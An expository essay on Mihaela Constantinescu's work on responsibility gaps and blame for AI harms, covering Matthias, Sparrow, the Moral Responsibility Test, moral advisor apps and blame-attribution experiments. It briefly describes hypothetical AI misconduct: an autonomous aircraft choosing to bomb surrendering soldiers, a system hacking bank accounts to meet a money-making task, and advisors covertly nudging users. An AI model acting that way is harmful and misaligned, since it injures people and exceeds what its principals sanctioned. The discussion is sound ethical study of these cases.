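# Mihaela Constantinescu on responsibility gaps and blame for AI harms

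## The responsibility gap and Constantinescu's question

Mihaela Constantinescu is a philosopher at the University of Bucharest who studies moral responsibility, including who deserves blame or praise when a person, a company or a machine causes something. Since 2021, much of that work has been about artificial intelligence. When an AI system gives ruinous advice or a robot injures someone, people look for somebody to blame. Constantinescu asks who, if anyone, can fairly be blamed, and she takes her standard of fairness largely from Aristotle.

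Constantinescu and her co-authors, chiefly Constantin Vică, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai, conclude that blaming an AI system makes no sense, because it lacks capacities that blame presupposes. They also conclude that a person who acts on an AI system's advice can still properly be blamed. In her own work, Constantinescu concludes that some uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, speech and images) leave nobody to blame for a harm, and that this gap closes only if the people involved understood the system and kept certain kinds of control over it.

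### What blame requires

Being morally responsible for an outcome means being a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Causing the outcome is not enough, since nobody blames a loose roof tile that falls and kills a passer-by.

Legal liability is another separate matter. It determines whom a court can punish or order to pay, and under some rules a manufacturer must compensate a customer even though nobody at the firm did anything wrong. Where AI is involved, liability can fail badly to match responsibility. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes cases in which nobody is liable under existing law, and others in which the wrong party is, such as the nearest human operator.

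A responsibility gap is a case in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. The idea is older than the worry about AI. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, repeats the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppy checking and management throughout the company, yet the courts could not identify any individual whose fault seemed to match the scale of the deaths. A storm that flattens a well-built house leaves no such gap, because although the owner may want someone to blame, on reflection nobody thinks there ought to be someone.

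An unsolved burglary isn't a responsibility gap either, because somebody is responsible even though the police don't know who. In a true gap, as *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out, there is no such person to find. Da Silva would loosen the definition a little, since in many of the standard cases some people are partly to blame, but their shares fall short of what the harm seems to demand. That correction is reasonable for cases involving ferries and committees, but the classic arguments about AI aim to show that nobody is to blame at all.

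They rely on two conditions, which Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, describes as the main criteria in both general moral philosophy and AI ethics. The control condition, also called the freedom condition, is that the agent caused the outcome and acted freely. If a bus brakes and a passenger falls against a stranger, breaking the stranger's glasses, the passenger has an excuse under this condition. The epistemic condition is that the agent knew, or could reasonably have known, what they were doing and what it meant morally. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with an allergy nobody had mentioned has an excuse under this condition. If the guest had mentioned the allergy a week earlier and the host forgot, the host would not have this excuse, because they could reasonably have known.

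Both conditions descend from Aristotle, whose own account also requires a choice made after deliberation.

### The machine that goes on learning

The argument in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the AI debate its vocabulary. It starts with ordinary machines, for which people already have a workable rule. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, usually in a manual, and by switching it on the operator accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. For example, if a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, whoever lit it is to blame, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles aren't meant to explode.

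Matthias explains this rule by saying that responsibility follows control. He holds that an agent has control only if they know the particular facts around their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. His use of "control" therefore includes both the epistemic condition and the control condition, and separating the two makes the argument easier to follow.

In one example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle drops into a hole. The technician could neither see the hole nor react in time, so neither condition is met. Matthias regards this as a plain accident, the kind whose losses society absorbs.

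In another version of the case, the vehicle has software that learns. After crossing a piece of ground, it stores an image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, then uses these records to choose later routes. The vehicle again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, so the operator does not meet the control condition. The programmer wrote a sound method and implemented it correctly, but the choice of route depended on records that the vehicle gathered after landing and the programmer never saw. The programmer therefore does not meet the epistemic condition, and so also lacked control over that choice.

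In a second example, an elevator system in an office tower adjusts itself to the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best achievable. But the system had changed its own settings by then, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular wait.

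Matthias argues that this loss of control grows from one technique to the next. In an old-fashioned program, a person wrote every line and can find and fix every error. Expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules, run in an order the programmer may not be able to follow, but people can still inspect the rules. A neural network has no rules to read, only numerical weights, and people can learn what it has stored only by testing it. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error while in use, so its designer has to permit mistakes. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program, which puts a further layer of machine-made code between designers and their product. A machine that moves about on its own may go wrong where its maker cannot see it.

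Matthias says little about why the machine is not to blame if neither its maker nor its operator is. The paper attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine itself, but sets aside whether such machines are really intelligent because the gap concerns the human side. Constantinescu's restatement adds the missing premise that systems programmed by humans do not look like moral agents (entities that can be morally responsible for what they do), and so cannot bear blame. It would then be unjust to blame the people and empty to blame the machine, and Matthias does not consider giving up such machines a realistic option.

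The weak spot in Matthias's argument is how much foresight he requires for blame. He holds that knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run within one per cent of their best performance isn't enough, because a statistic doesn't rule out a particular error. This seems too quick, since someone who sells a machine knowing that it will fail in a small share of cases knows something morally relevant, even without knowing which cases. Matthias partly concedes this. He allows that a manufacturer who didn't properly warn of the dangers might be responsible for selling the elevators, but insists that this is different from being responsible for the executive's lost half hour.

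Another of the paper's examples creates a further problem for the argument. A program for detecting lung cancer, meant for places with no senior pathologist, almost never misses a cancer but sometimes reports one in a healthy patient. Its designers chose that balance because a false alarm is the less dangerous mistake, so they knew what sort of error they were accepting. If they are blameless, it is because the choice was defensible, so the case doesn't show the kind of gap the elevator example was supposed to reveal.

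### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the same worry to war and examines much more closely whether the machine itself could be responsible. He was responding to the United States Army's plan to field what the press called a robot army by 2012. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI attacks for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

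Sparrow first considers the programmers. If they were negligent, they are to blame and there is no puzzle. But they may have told the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who send it into battle take on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Past some point the programmers meet neither condition, and he compares them to parents whose grown children have left their care.

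The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, and is the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the deaths. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons of 2007, and to any weapon whose autonomy amounts only to unpredictability. But Sparrow argues that it no longer applies once a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. The officer then fails the control condition, but still seems to meet the epistemic condition, having known that something like this could happen. A critic could therefore object that knowingly releasing a thing one cannot control is itself a free and informed act. Sparrow replies that this would make the officer entirely responsible for actions the officer could not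 control, and would risk an unfair punishment.

That leaves the machine. The two conditions do little to rule it out, because in the example it acted on its own reasons and with full knowledge of the situation. Sparrow turns to a different requirement. On his account, to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a proper object of punishment or reward, and punishment must involve suffering. People could lock up, damage or destroy the machine, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way they found morally compelling, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach that point. If they did, they would be persons, and sending them to die in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of building them.

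Child soldiers fall between the two positions. A child sent to kill makes real decisions that the commander does not control, but cannot grasp the full moral meaning of killing. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to fall there too for the foreseeable future, acting too independently for their users to be held responsible while being unable to bear responsibility themselves.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is wrong because they typically make it impossible to hold anyone answerable for the deaths they cause. Justice in the conduct of war requires that someone be answerable for each death, since killing people with nobody answerable treats them like vermin. Holding the officer responsible would only move the injustice from the victims to the officer. Matthias thinks society has to live with learning machines and find some way of dealing with the responsibility gap, whereas Sparrow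 thinks armies should not use weapons that create it.

Sparrow accepts that the obvious remedy, keeping a human in charge of the final decision, would work for a while. But combat is getting faster than human reactions, and the radio links needed for supervision are easy to attack. The problem can also remain even when a human approves the decision. A fighter pilot may fire because an AI system has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, and Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is then to blame. Constantinescu and co-authors later took up a similar question about people who follow an AI system's moral advice.

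### Constantinescu's work since 2013

Constantinescu studied companies before turning to AI. A doctorate on the moral responsibility of organisations, finished in 2013, included a research stay in Rotterdam with the business ethicist Muel Kaptein. That year, in *Attributions of moral responsibility*, Constantinescu (2013) argued that a corporation can satisfy Aristotle's conditions for blame, as a "secondary" moral agent whose internal practices make this possible. Constantinescu's later refusal to blame AI systems therefore doesn't rest on a rule that only individual humans can be blameworthy.

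In the first of the main AI papers, *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021) ask whether people who delegate control to AI also delegate responsibility. They argue that AI systems lack practical wisdom, the ability, gained through experience, to judge rightly in a particular situation, and turn their attention to the people who design the systems.

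Constantinescu's *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to December 2025, lists three journal articles on AI and robots from 2022. One, with Vică, Uszkai and Voinea, is about artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems that give people moral advice but leave the decision to them. That article contains the four-question Moral Responsibility Test. Another, with the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, is about whether robots could be virtuous. The third, with Uszkai, Vică and Voinea, is about children's friendships with robots.

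The current project runs from 2024 to 2028 on a 1.5 million euro grant from the European Research Council. It studies avatars, the digital or robotic figures that stand in for people. According to *Moral responsibility in emergent avatar communities*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, its aims include finding out whether acting through avatars increases or reduces a person's own responsibility, and how blame should work among the people, organisations and artificial systems involved.

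Constantinescu returned to the responsibility gap in two papers from 2025. One, written with Kaptein, is about organisations that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the other, which she wrote alone, she argues that avatars partly run by generative AI open a "proxy gap", and sets out four conditions under which the person an avatar represents is still to blame.

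## Can the AI itself be blamed?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains blame largely through excuses. He explains voluntary action in Book III (chapters 1 to 5) and Book V (chapters 8 and 9) by describing what makes an act involuntary. In *Blame It on the AI?*, Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) use these chapters to work out whether a machine could be to blame for anything, and find three kinds of excuse in them.

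Force excuses people when the cause of what happens lies outside them, as when the wind carries a ship and its crew along. A driver whose car goes out of control because of a manufacturing fault has the same excuse.

Ignorance excuses someone who gives a thirsty person a poisoned drink if they couldn't reasonably have known about the poison. Drunk people may also not know what they are doing, but they are to blame for their ignorance because they brought it on themselves. Aristotle also expects the person who handed over the poison to regret it. The co-authors treat this regret as a condition of being excused, which seems odd, since a later feeling can't change what the person knew at the time. Regret makes more sense as evidence that the act went against what the person wanted. Aristotle calls such acts "involuntary", and calls an act done in ignorance but not regretted merely "not voluntary".

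A man acts under compulsion when he does something shameful because a tyrant will otherwise kill his family. Aristotle calls such acts mixed because the man chooses to do them but would never do so in normal circumstances. On the co-authors' reading, he escapes blame only if he takes no pleasure in the act, no human being could have resisted the pressure, and refusing would have done more harm.

The co-authors conclude that blame requires a deliberate decision (prohairesis) as well as a voluntary act. A deliberate decision is a choice that follows from thinking the matter through beforehand. Aristotle thinks that children and animals act voluntarily. A dog that takes meat off the table is neither forced nor mistaken about what it is doing, but it cannot make a deliberate decision. The co-authors acknowledge that other scholars, such as Sarah Broadie, think Aristotle requires only a voluntary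 act for blame. Book V gives this reading some support. Aristotle says there that a person who lashes out in anger, knowingly but without deliberating, has committed an injustice, even if they are not an unjust person, and most people would blame them for it.

### Four questions in order

The Moral Responsibility Test, the co-authors' modern version of this account, requires only the capacity to evaluate an act morally. This avoids the problem of the angry person, because someone who lashes out has that capacity but failed to use it.

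| Question | What it asks | Who would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did you cause the outcome through something you started and controlled, or failed to do? | The crew on the wind-driven ship |
| Freedom | Did you act uncoerced, from your own will and intention? | The man threatened by the tyrant |
| Knowledge | Did you know the relevant details of the situation? | The person who served the poisoned drink |
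| Deliberation | Can you judge what the act means morally, given its purpose? | A young child or an animal |

The causation and freedom questions together test for the control condition, and anything that passes both is an agent. The knowledge and deliberation questions test for the epistemic condition, and an agent that also passes these is a moral agent. Agency comes first because nothing can act rightly or wrongly unless it can act. Something that had knowledge but could never act might deserve moral consideration, but it couldn't do wrong. The co-authors complain that people debating AI often ask whether a machine could have moral knowledge without first asking whether it is an agent.

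They also wrote the test as a few lines of simple code, so that an AI advisor could take its user through the questions. The code sets the order of the questions but doesn't weight them.

### Adam, Zack and the app

The co-authors apply the test to a case adapted from Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they treat him, he may live another ten years at a low quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should do what is best for the greatest number. In Sparrow's version he often favoured his family anyway, but in the co-authors' version he has always put others first.

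Adam can't decide, so he installs an artificial moral advisor on his phone. Sparrow's app learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, and it reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Constantinescu and her co-authors make the app more personal, following a design by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. Adam enters his own moral preferences, experts set some basic limits, and the app recommends what best fits both. Suppose it recommends letting Zack die, and Adam follows the recommendation.

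The co-authors argue that the app didn't cause Zack's death, even if its advice made it more likely. Adam had to make the decision, chose to consult the app, and told the doctors what to do, so the app was an instrument in a chain of events that he started. This is partly convincing, but Adam would also have made the final decision if he had asked a priest. The co-authors answer that a human advisor can act for purposes of their own, while an app's purposes come from its users and developers. Their case therefore depends much more on where the app's purposes come from than on its only giving advice.

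The app fails the freedom question for a similar reason. Its training data limit what it can recommend, and it can't change the preferences that Adam entered. The co-authors anticipate the objection that other people influence humans too, and respond by comparing two voters. One reads a newspaper article praising a candidate and votes for that candidate. The other votes the same way under threat of death. Only the newspaper reader can still choose their own rules for action, and the co-authors think the app is more like the threatened voter.

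That comparison doesn't quite work. The threatened voter wants to vote differently, and the threat overrides that wish. By the co-authors' own account, the app has no will of its own, so its training has nothing to override. It is more accurate to call the app neither free nor coerced, so it still fails the test.

The standard for knowledge is what an agent could reasonably be expected to know in the circumstances. The app depends on what Adam tells it. Even after processing a huge amount of data, it may miss the one fact about Zack's life that matters unless someone volunteers it or has programmed the app to ask. A human advisor would draw on their own experience to work out what to ask.

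### Practical wisdom

Constantinescu and her co-authors argue that the app doesn't meet the deliberation criterion because moral deliberation takes practical wisdom, which it lacks. General rules don't settle particular cases by themselves, so somebody has to judge which features of a situation matter.

Constantinescu and colleagues set out the argument in 2021. They allow that a machine-learning system might display intellectual virtues that require only study, such as scientific knowledge. Practical wisdom is harder because it requires practice. A more basic obstacle is that, for Aristotle, people develop virtues of character such as courage by training the appetites and desires they already have, and an AI system has no desires to train.

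Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, distinguish being virtuous from behaving virtuously. They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle, who might be pushed to safety by a person, a stone rolling down a mountainside, or a robot. If the robot had only a general instruction to protect children and had to work out what this required, they accept that it would be acting more like the person than the stone, but still not as a virtuous person does. A virtuous person helps willingly, out of a settled character, without having to work out each time whether there is good reason to help, whereas the robot calculates an answer from its training data. They say that AI can have at most "functional" practical wisdom, which produces the right behaviour without any understanding of it.

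Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion without relying on practical wisdom. In a companion case, Brian is bad at compound interest and uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and nobody thinks the worse of him. Adam's reliance on an app seems shallow because a moral dilemma, unlike a sum, belongs to the person facing it. The weight of moral advice also depends on the life of the person giving it, so the same words can be profound from someone who has faced such a choice and banal on a tea towel, and a machine has no such life. Sparrow also doubts that guilt could ruin a machine's life or forgiveness transform it, and so doubts that it could feel remorse. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies that this may only describe how human morality works. A machine might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being capable of remorse.

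Constantinescu has not changed position since. Constantinescu's (2026) chapter *Sunt mașinile algoritmice asemenea minților morale umane?* (roughly, "Are algorithmic machines like human moral minds?") starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. According to the publisher's AI-generated synopsis, the chapter concludes that machines cannot act from genuine moral motivation and that human ethical deliberation is not algorithmic. Gödel's theorems alone could not establish this, because philosophers still dispute whether human minds escape the limits on formal systems.

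Practical wisdom is also too high a standard for blame. Aristotle thinks that nobody can have it without being good, so cruel and greedy people lack it, yet they are the people we most want to blame. The 2021 paper argues that AI systems aren't morally responsible because they lack practical wisdom, and the same reasoning would excuse these people too. The deliberation question in the 2022 test is better because it concerns a capacity. A cruel adult can judge what an act means morally, even if they judge badly or don't care. To show that an AI system is beyond blame, one would have to show that it lacks the capacity for moral judgement altogether, not just that it is unwise.

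Constantinescu and Crisp make this harder to show. They accept for the sake of argument that AI can act at all, and allow that it may arguably act with knowledge and from rational choice, now or soon. In their view, it falls short because it lacks a firm character. Yet *Blame It on the AI?*, which Constantinescu co-wrote and which came out two months earlier, argued that AI met neither the knowledge nor the deliberation requirement. Moreover, virtue requires a firm character, but we still blame people who lack one.

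### Does having a maker excuse the machine?

Two of the app's four failures depend on the claim that its goals come from other people. Gogoshin points out that human values also come partly from outside. If that were enough to place the cause of an act outside the agent, humans would have an excuse for their acts too.

Aristotle considers a version of this worry in Book III, chapter 5, and answers that people are partly responsible for their own characters because they form them through what they repeatedly do. The co-authors could use this answer to separate adults from simple programs, but it helps less with machines that learn from their own activity. In Matthias's Mars example, the vehicle's past driving also shaped its later choices.

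Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele’s Digital Zygote*, discuss a thought experiment that is more favourable to the co-authors. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She creates a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will bring about a particular event thirty years later. Ernie grows up rational and self-controlled, and deliberates before acting. Still, it seems wrong to blame him and natural to blame Diana.

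But Diana planned this exact act, whereas AI developers can't foresee a neural network's particular outputs. Søgaard and Stamatiou point out that a network starts from random numbers, learns from randomly chosen batches of data and ends up as one of perhaps billions of possible networks. In how much they can foresee, developers are more like parents than like Diana, which weakens the claim that the machine's acts are really theirs.

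In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses the comparison with parents to argue that sufficiently autonomous AI systems are new agents in their own right. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it fits this definition. List argues that companies and some robots fit it too, because explaining what they do requires treating them as having beliefs and goals. Designers help bring a system into existence, as parents do with a child, but it doesn't follow that they are responsible for everything it later does. Some systems might evolve inside a computer without any human designer.

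List doesn't think this alone makes a system blameworthy. Being a moral agent is more demanding. List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to be moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that "moral" AI is too much to require, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality.

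The co-authors respond to List in a footnote, saying that their four conditions give strong reasons for scepticism and that even these more autonomous systems would fail them. This reply is circular on causation and freedom. They say AI fails those two conditions because its goals come from people, but List denies that the origin of a system's goals settles who the agent is. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Constantinescu's earlier view that companies can be blameworthy, since people also create companies and give them their purposes. Constantinescu could answer that a company contains people who can deliberate, and List accepts that groups consist of human agents while AI systems are usually just made by them. That is a good answer, but it makes deliberation the deciding issue, and the origin of the goals then matters little.

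### What an AI agent can find out

The reasons about missing context are now the most outdated. The co-authors were writing about a hypothetical app that took in a user's preferences and gave advice. The AI agents of 2026 can search files and the web, ask follow-up questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Given access, one could read Zack's letters and ask Adam whether his father had ever talked about organ donation. Such a system is no longer limited to what its user thinks to tell it, and no one has to script its questions in advance.

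It still couldn't discover a remark that Zack made over dinner and nobody wrote down, but neither could a hospital ethicist, and the test only requires an agent to know what it reasonably could. Gogoshin goes further and imagines Hal, an AI system that has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Since Hal knows Adam best, and Adam was the person who knew his father best, Hal may be better placed to advise Adam than any human. Gogoshin grants that Hal may have no values of its own and that the decision remains Adam's responsibility.

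The remaining claim in Constantinescu and her co-authors' argument is that an advisor without a life of its own won't recognise which facts matter. That may be right, but it is now a claim about judgement, so it belongs under the question of deliberation. Their point that the user always takes the final step is also somewhat weaker now, since an AI agent can send the email or file the form itself. People still generally set the agent's task, so the argument about borrowed goals applies as much as it did in 2022.

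### One failure or four

If the co-authors are right about Aristotle, an AI system could pass the first three questions and still not be to blame. Like a dog or a young child, it would act voluntarily but be unable to make a deliberate decision. The co-authors' reading directly explains why dogs and young children are not to blame, whereas Broadie's, on which blame requires only a voluntary act, needs some other explanation. Their reading also lets them give up their more doubtful claims about causation, freedom and knowledge without changing their verdict, provided that AI does lack the capacity for moral judgement.

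Some philosophers would reject that last claim because they think behaviour is the only fair test. If a robot consistently acts as a moral person would, they see no reason to ask what is going on inside it. Constantinescu and Crisp concede that critics who find their standard too centred on humans "may be right". But they reply that this is what virtue means in the Aristotelian tradition, and that current and near-future AI doesn't qualify. They leave open whether some very different AI might qualify in the distant future, perhaps one that could weigh its own happiness against that of others and set its own priorities. They give readers who don't accept Aristotle's account of character little reason to accept their conclusion about machines.

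Constantinescu and her co-authors give a different reason for asking all four questions. They say responsibility comes in degrees, so the app might have partly met some conditions and been partly responsible. But they also say that nothing counts as a moral agent unless it can fully meet all four, and they offer only rules of thumb for where that threshold lies.

These claims are consistent if the threshold applies to what something is generally able to do, and the degrees apply to particular occasions. An adult who normally has all four capacities may be frightened or badly informed on a given day, and is then less to blame for what they do. Something that has always lacked one of the capacities can't be blamed to any degree. Children are the difficult case, since they acquire the capacities gradually and nobody can say exactly when they reach the threshold. The app, as the co-authors describe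 it, is well below the threshold, so it bears none of the blame for Zack's death.

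## Blame for users who take AI advice, and for designers

With the app ruled out, Adam looks like the person responsible for Zack's death. In their 2022 paper, Constantinescu and colleagues conclude more generally that a person who acts on an artificial moral advisor's advice is fully responsible for the outcome. Shifting the blame to the advisor is a mistake because it assumes that an advisor can bear blame.

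This argument is incomplete, because showing that the app isn't to blame doesn't show that a human is. In a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame. Adam is responsible because he meets the four conditions himself: he instructed the doctors, nobody forced him, he knew what each choice would mean for Zack, and he is an adult who can judge the moral significance of his choice. Other users may not meet the conditions so easily.

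The co-authors also say they are setting aside how to assign responsibility among the humans involved. They hold the user responsible without settling whether the developers or the company selling the app are also to blame.

### How advice can add to blame

The co-authors argue that good advice can increase a person's responsibility. In their example, a researcher is choosing among five lines of experiment, each with different moral implications for society. An AI advisor sets out the possible outcomes of each line and how they are connected, then discusses them with the researcher, comparing each line against several ethical frameworks. The researcher still weighs the considerations and makes the choice.

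By then the researcher knows more than a colleague who chose without help, and has thought harder about what the choice means. The researcher therefore deserves more blame than the colleague would for a harmful choice, and more praise for a good one.

The claim about blame is more convincing than the claim about credit, because someone who works out the right answer to a hard moral problem alone often seems to deserve more credit than someone who had help. The fourth question of the Moral Responsibility Test concerns the capacity to deliberate, which the researcher had before opening the app. The advisor helps the researcher use that capacity well, so the extra blame comes mainly from the extra knowledge.

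If knowledge adds to blame, people might avoid advisors to stay blameless. This wouldn't work for long, because the epistemic condition covers what someone could reasonably have known. Once a good advisor is cheap and easy to use, failing to consult it before a serious decision could be careless.

The researcher's blame can grow without reducing anyone else's. The co-authors quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Two burglars who ransack a house together are not each half as guilty as one who does it alone. If one acted under threat, that burglar has an excuse, but the other doesn't become guiltier. Each person's responsibility depends on how far they meet the conditions.

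### Verdicts and questions

Constantinescu and her co-authors prefer an advisor that questions its user to one that gives a verdict, as Adam's app did. They take the idea from the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, who call such an advisor Socratic. The user can challenge the advisor's results and the values behind them, change those values, and find out how it reached its advice. Some apps for separated parents already do something similar on a small scale. They flag emotionally charged phrases in a message before the parent sends it, so the parent can reconsider.

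Constantinescu and her co-authors worry about verdicts because, on their account, people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions. Someone who hands every hard decision to an app misses that practice and may do the right thing each time without learning why it was right.

Two of the four co-authors developed this contrast without Constantinescu in *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024), which distinguishes learning by deference from learning by inspiration. Sonja defers if she believes it is raining because Rahij tells her so, and learns by inspiration if he points at the window and she sees the rain herself. Deference is often sensible, for example about who the last Byzantine emperor was, which nobody alive can check for themselves. But a person who defers on moral matters relies on the authority being right, and is no wiser if the authority disappears.

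Another advantage of inspiration is that a chatbot's question can be useful even if the chatbot understands nothing, because the user does the checking. In a similar case between two people, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. He hasn't read it, but the joke makes her think back over the draft, and she finds a real mistake.

Landes and colleagues compare the loss of moral skill to how constant use of satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. The comparison is suggestive, but finding a route is a much narrower skill than moral judgement, and someone who uses an app for one dilemma still makes plenty of other moral decisions without help.

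Even if years of verdicts from such an app did leave people unable to judge for themselves, an adult who let this happen would still be to blame on Aristotle's view, much like a drunk who doesn't know what he is doing. It would be harder to blame someone who had relied on the app since childhood and never had the chance to learn to judge.

### Users who can't check, can't wait or don't notice

The researcher has plenty of time and an advisor that explains itself. Many people who take AI advice have neither.

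Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a doctor who uses an AI system to make diagnoses. The doctor can't see how the system tells a positive case from a negative one, and its designers largely can't either. If the diagnosis is wrong, blame depends on what the doctor knew or should have known. The doctor has an excuse if the system had a good record and the doctor saw no warning signs, but not if the doctor ignored symptoms that plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

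Time pressure works in a similar way. Sparrow's fighter pilot, misled by an AI system, may have had only seconds to decide. Time pressure isn't coercion, but it limits what the pilot could reasonably have found out. Some of the blame may then belong to an earlier decision, such as sending pilots up with a system they would have no time to question.

Unnoticed nudging is the hardest case for the 2022 paper. Its co-authors accept that an advisor could nudge people without their realising it, for instance by making them feel guilty, but don't count this as coercion. In their comparison of the two voters, a nudged user is closer to the newspaper reader than to the voter under threat. But the reader knows that the article is meant to persuade, while a user who doesn't notice the nudge is missing an important fact about their situation and so partly fails the knowledge question. Calling this user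 fully responsible is too harsh, and the co-authors can agree, since they hold that responsibility comes in degrees. A developer who built in the nudge is to blame for it. If the system learned to nudge users during training and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be nobody to take the rest of the blame.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Constantinescu and her co-authors ended their paper by suggesting that researchers test what people think about users who get advice from AI. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read stories about a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was active in some versions and inactive in others, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100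 to 100.

| Outcome | Change in driver's rating when the AI was active | Change in AI's rating when it was active |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Down 28 points | Up 47 points |
| Crash avoided | Down 43 points | Up 137 points |

After a crash, participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

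Longin and colleagues had considered that people might hold a better-informed driver more responsible, as Constantinescu and her co-authors would expect, but participants rated that driver less responsible. This is only weak evidence against the 2022 paper, since a vibrating steering wheel is very different from the researcher's long conversation. In one respect the ratings fit the paper quite well, because the assistant's responsibility rating rose by more than the driver's fell, so participants weren't simply dividing up a fixed amount of responsibility.

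A follow-up with 194 people used the crash story with a warning device that had no AI. When the device was active, its rating didn't rise, and the driver's average rating was 17 points lower, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Calling something AI therefore seems to make people more willing to hold it responsible, but the label's effect on how they judge the driver is less clear.

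Whether a person received advice may matter more than whether it came from an AI or a human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how responsibility was divided between an advisor and the person who made the decision, with higher scores putting more on the advisor. When that person followed selfish advice, the average score was about 36 for an AI advisor and 38 for a human one, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Constantinescu and her co-authors think it matters a great deal that a human advisor has purposes of their own and an app does not, but the participants assigned almost the same share of responsibility to both.

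People judge an AI system more severely when it acts on its own. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. Every participant read the same story, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the difference arose because the AI chose the method.

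These ratings cannot show who deserves blame. Longin and colleagues' participants held the assistant responsible while also describing it as a tool, and gave it 86 points more responsibility for an avoided crash than for a crash. Those judgements are hard to defend together. The ratings can still show whether people are likely to blame users too little, or whether users are likely to blame themselves too little.

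*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* offers some evidence that users shift blame to AI. Students with open access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for right answers and attribute wrong ones to the AI. Students whom the researchers prompted to reflect showed less of this bias. This is mildly encouraging for AI advisors that ask users questions, although the experiment didn't establish why reflection helped.

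### What designers should know

When a user has an excuse, the blame may instead fall on the people who built the system. Constantinescu and colleagues discussed them in a 2021 paper whose subtitle refers to "the hard problem of context". They never formally define the phrase, but it seems to mean that a machine without practical wisdom has difficulty judging what matters in a particular situation.

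Self-driving cars are one of their examples. In a large international survey about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, people in a group of countries the researchers called Southern preferred saving the young more strongly than people in the Eastern group did. A car programmed with a single rule would therefore go against many people's moral views somewhere. The survey shows that choosing the rule is a moral decision that a human has to make, though people's preferences don't settle what the car ought to do.

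The co-authors borrow a three-part division from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Ethics by design means building moral reasoning into the machine. Ethics in design concerns how people develop it, and ethics for designers concerns the character and training of those people. Since the co-authors doubt that a machine can be a moral agent, they place most of their hope in the people who develop it.

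Aristotle's intellectual virtues include scientific knowledge, intuitive understanding and theoretical wisdom, which deal with what cannot be otherwise, as well as craft and practical wisdom, which deal with things that vary. The co-authors want designers to cultivate intellectual virtues and virtues of character together, but practical wisdom matters most. For example, no technical standard fully settles how human a children's robot should look, so someone has to think about the children who will use it.

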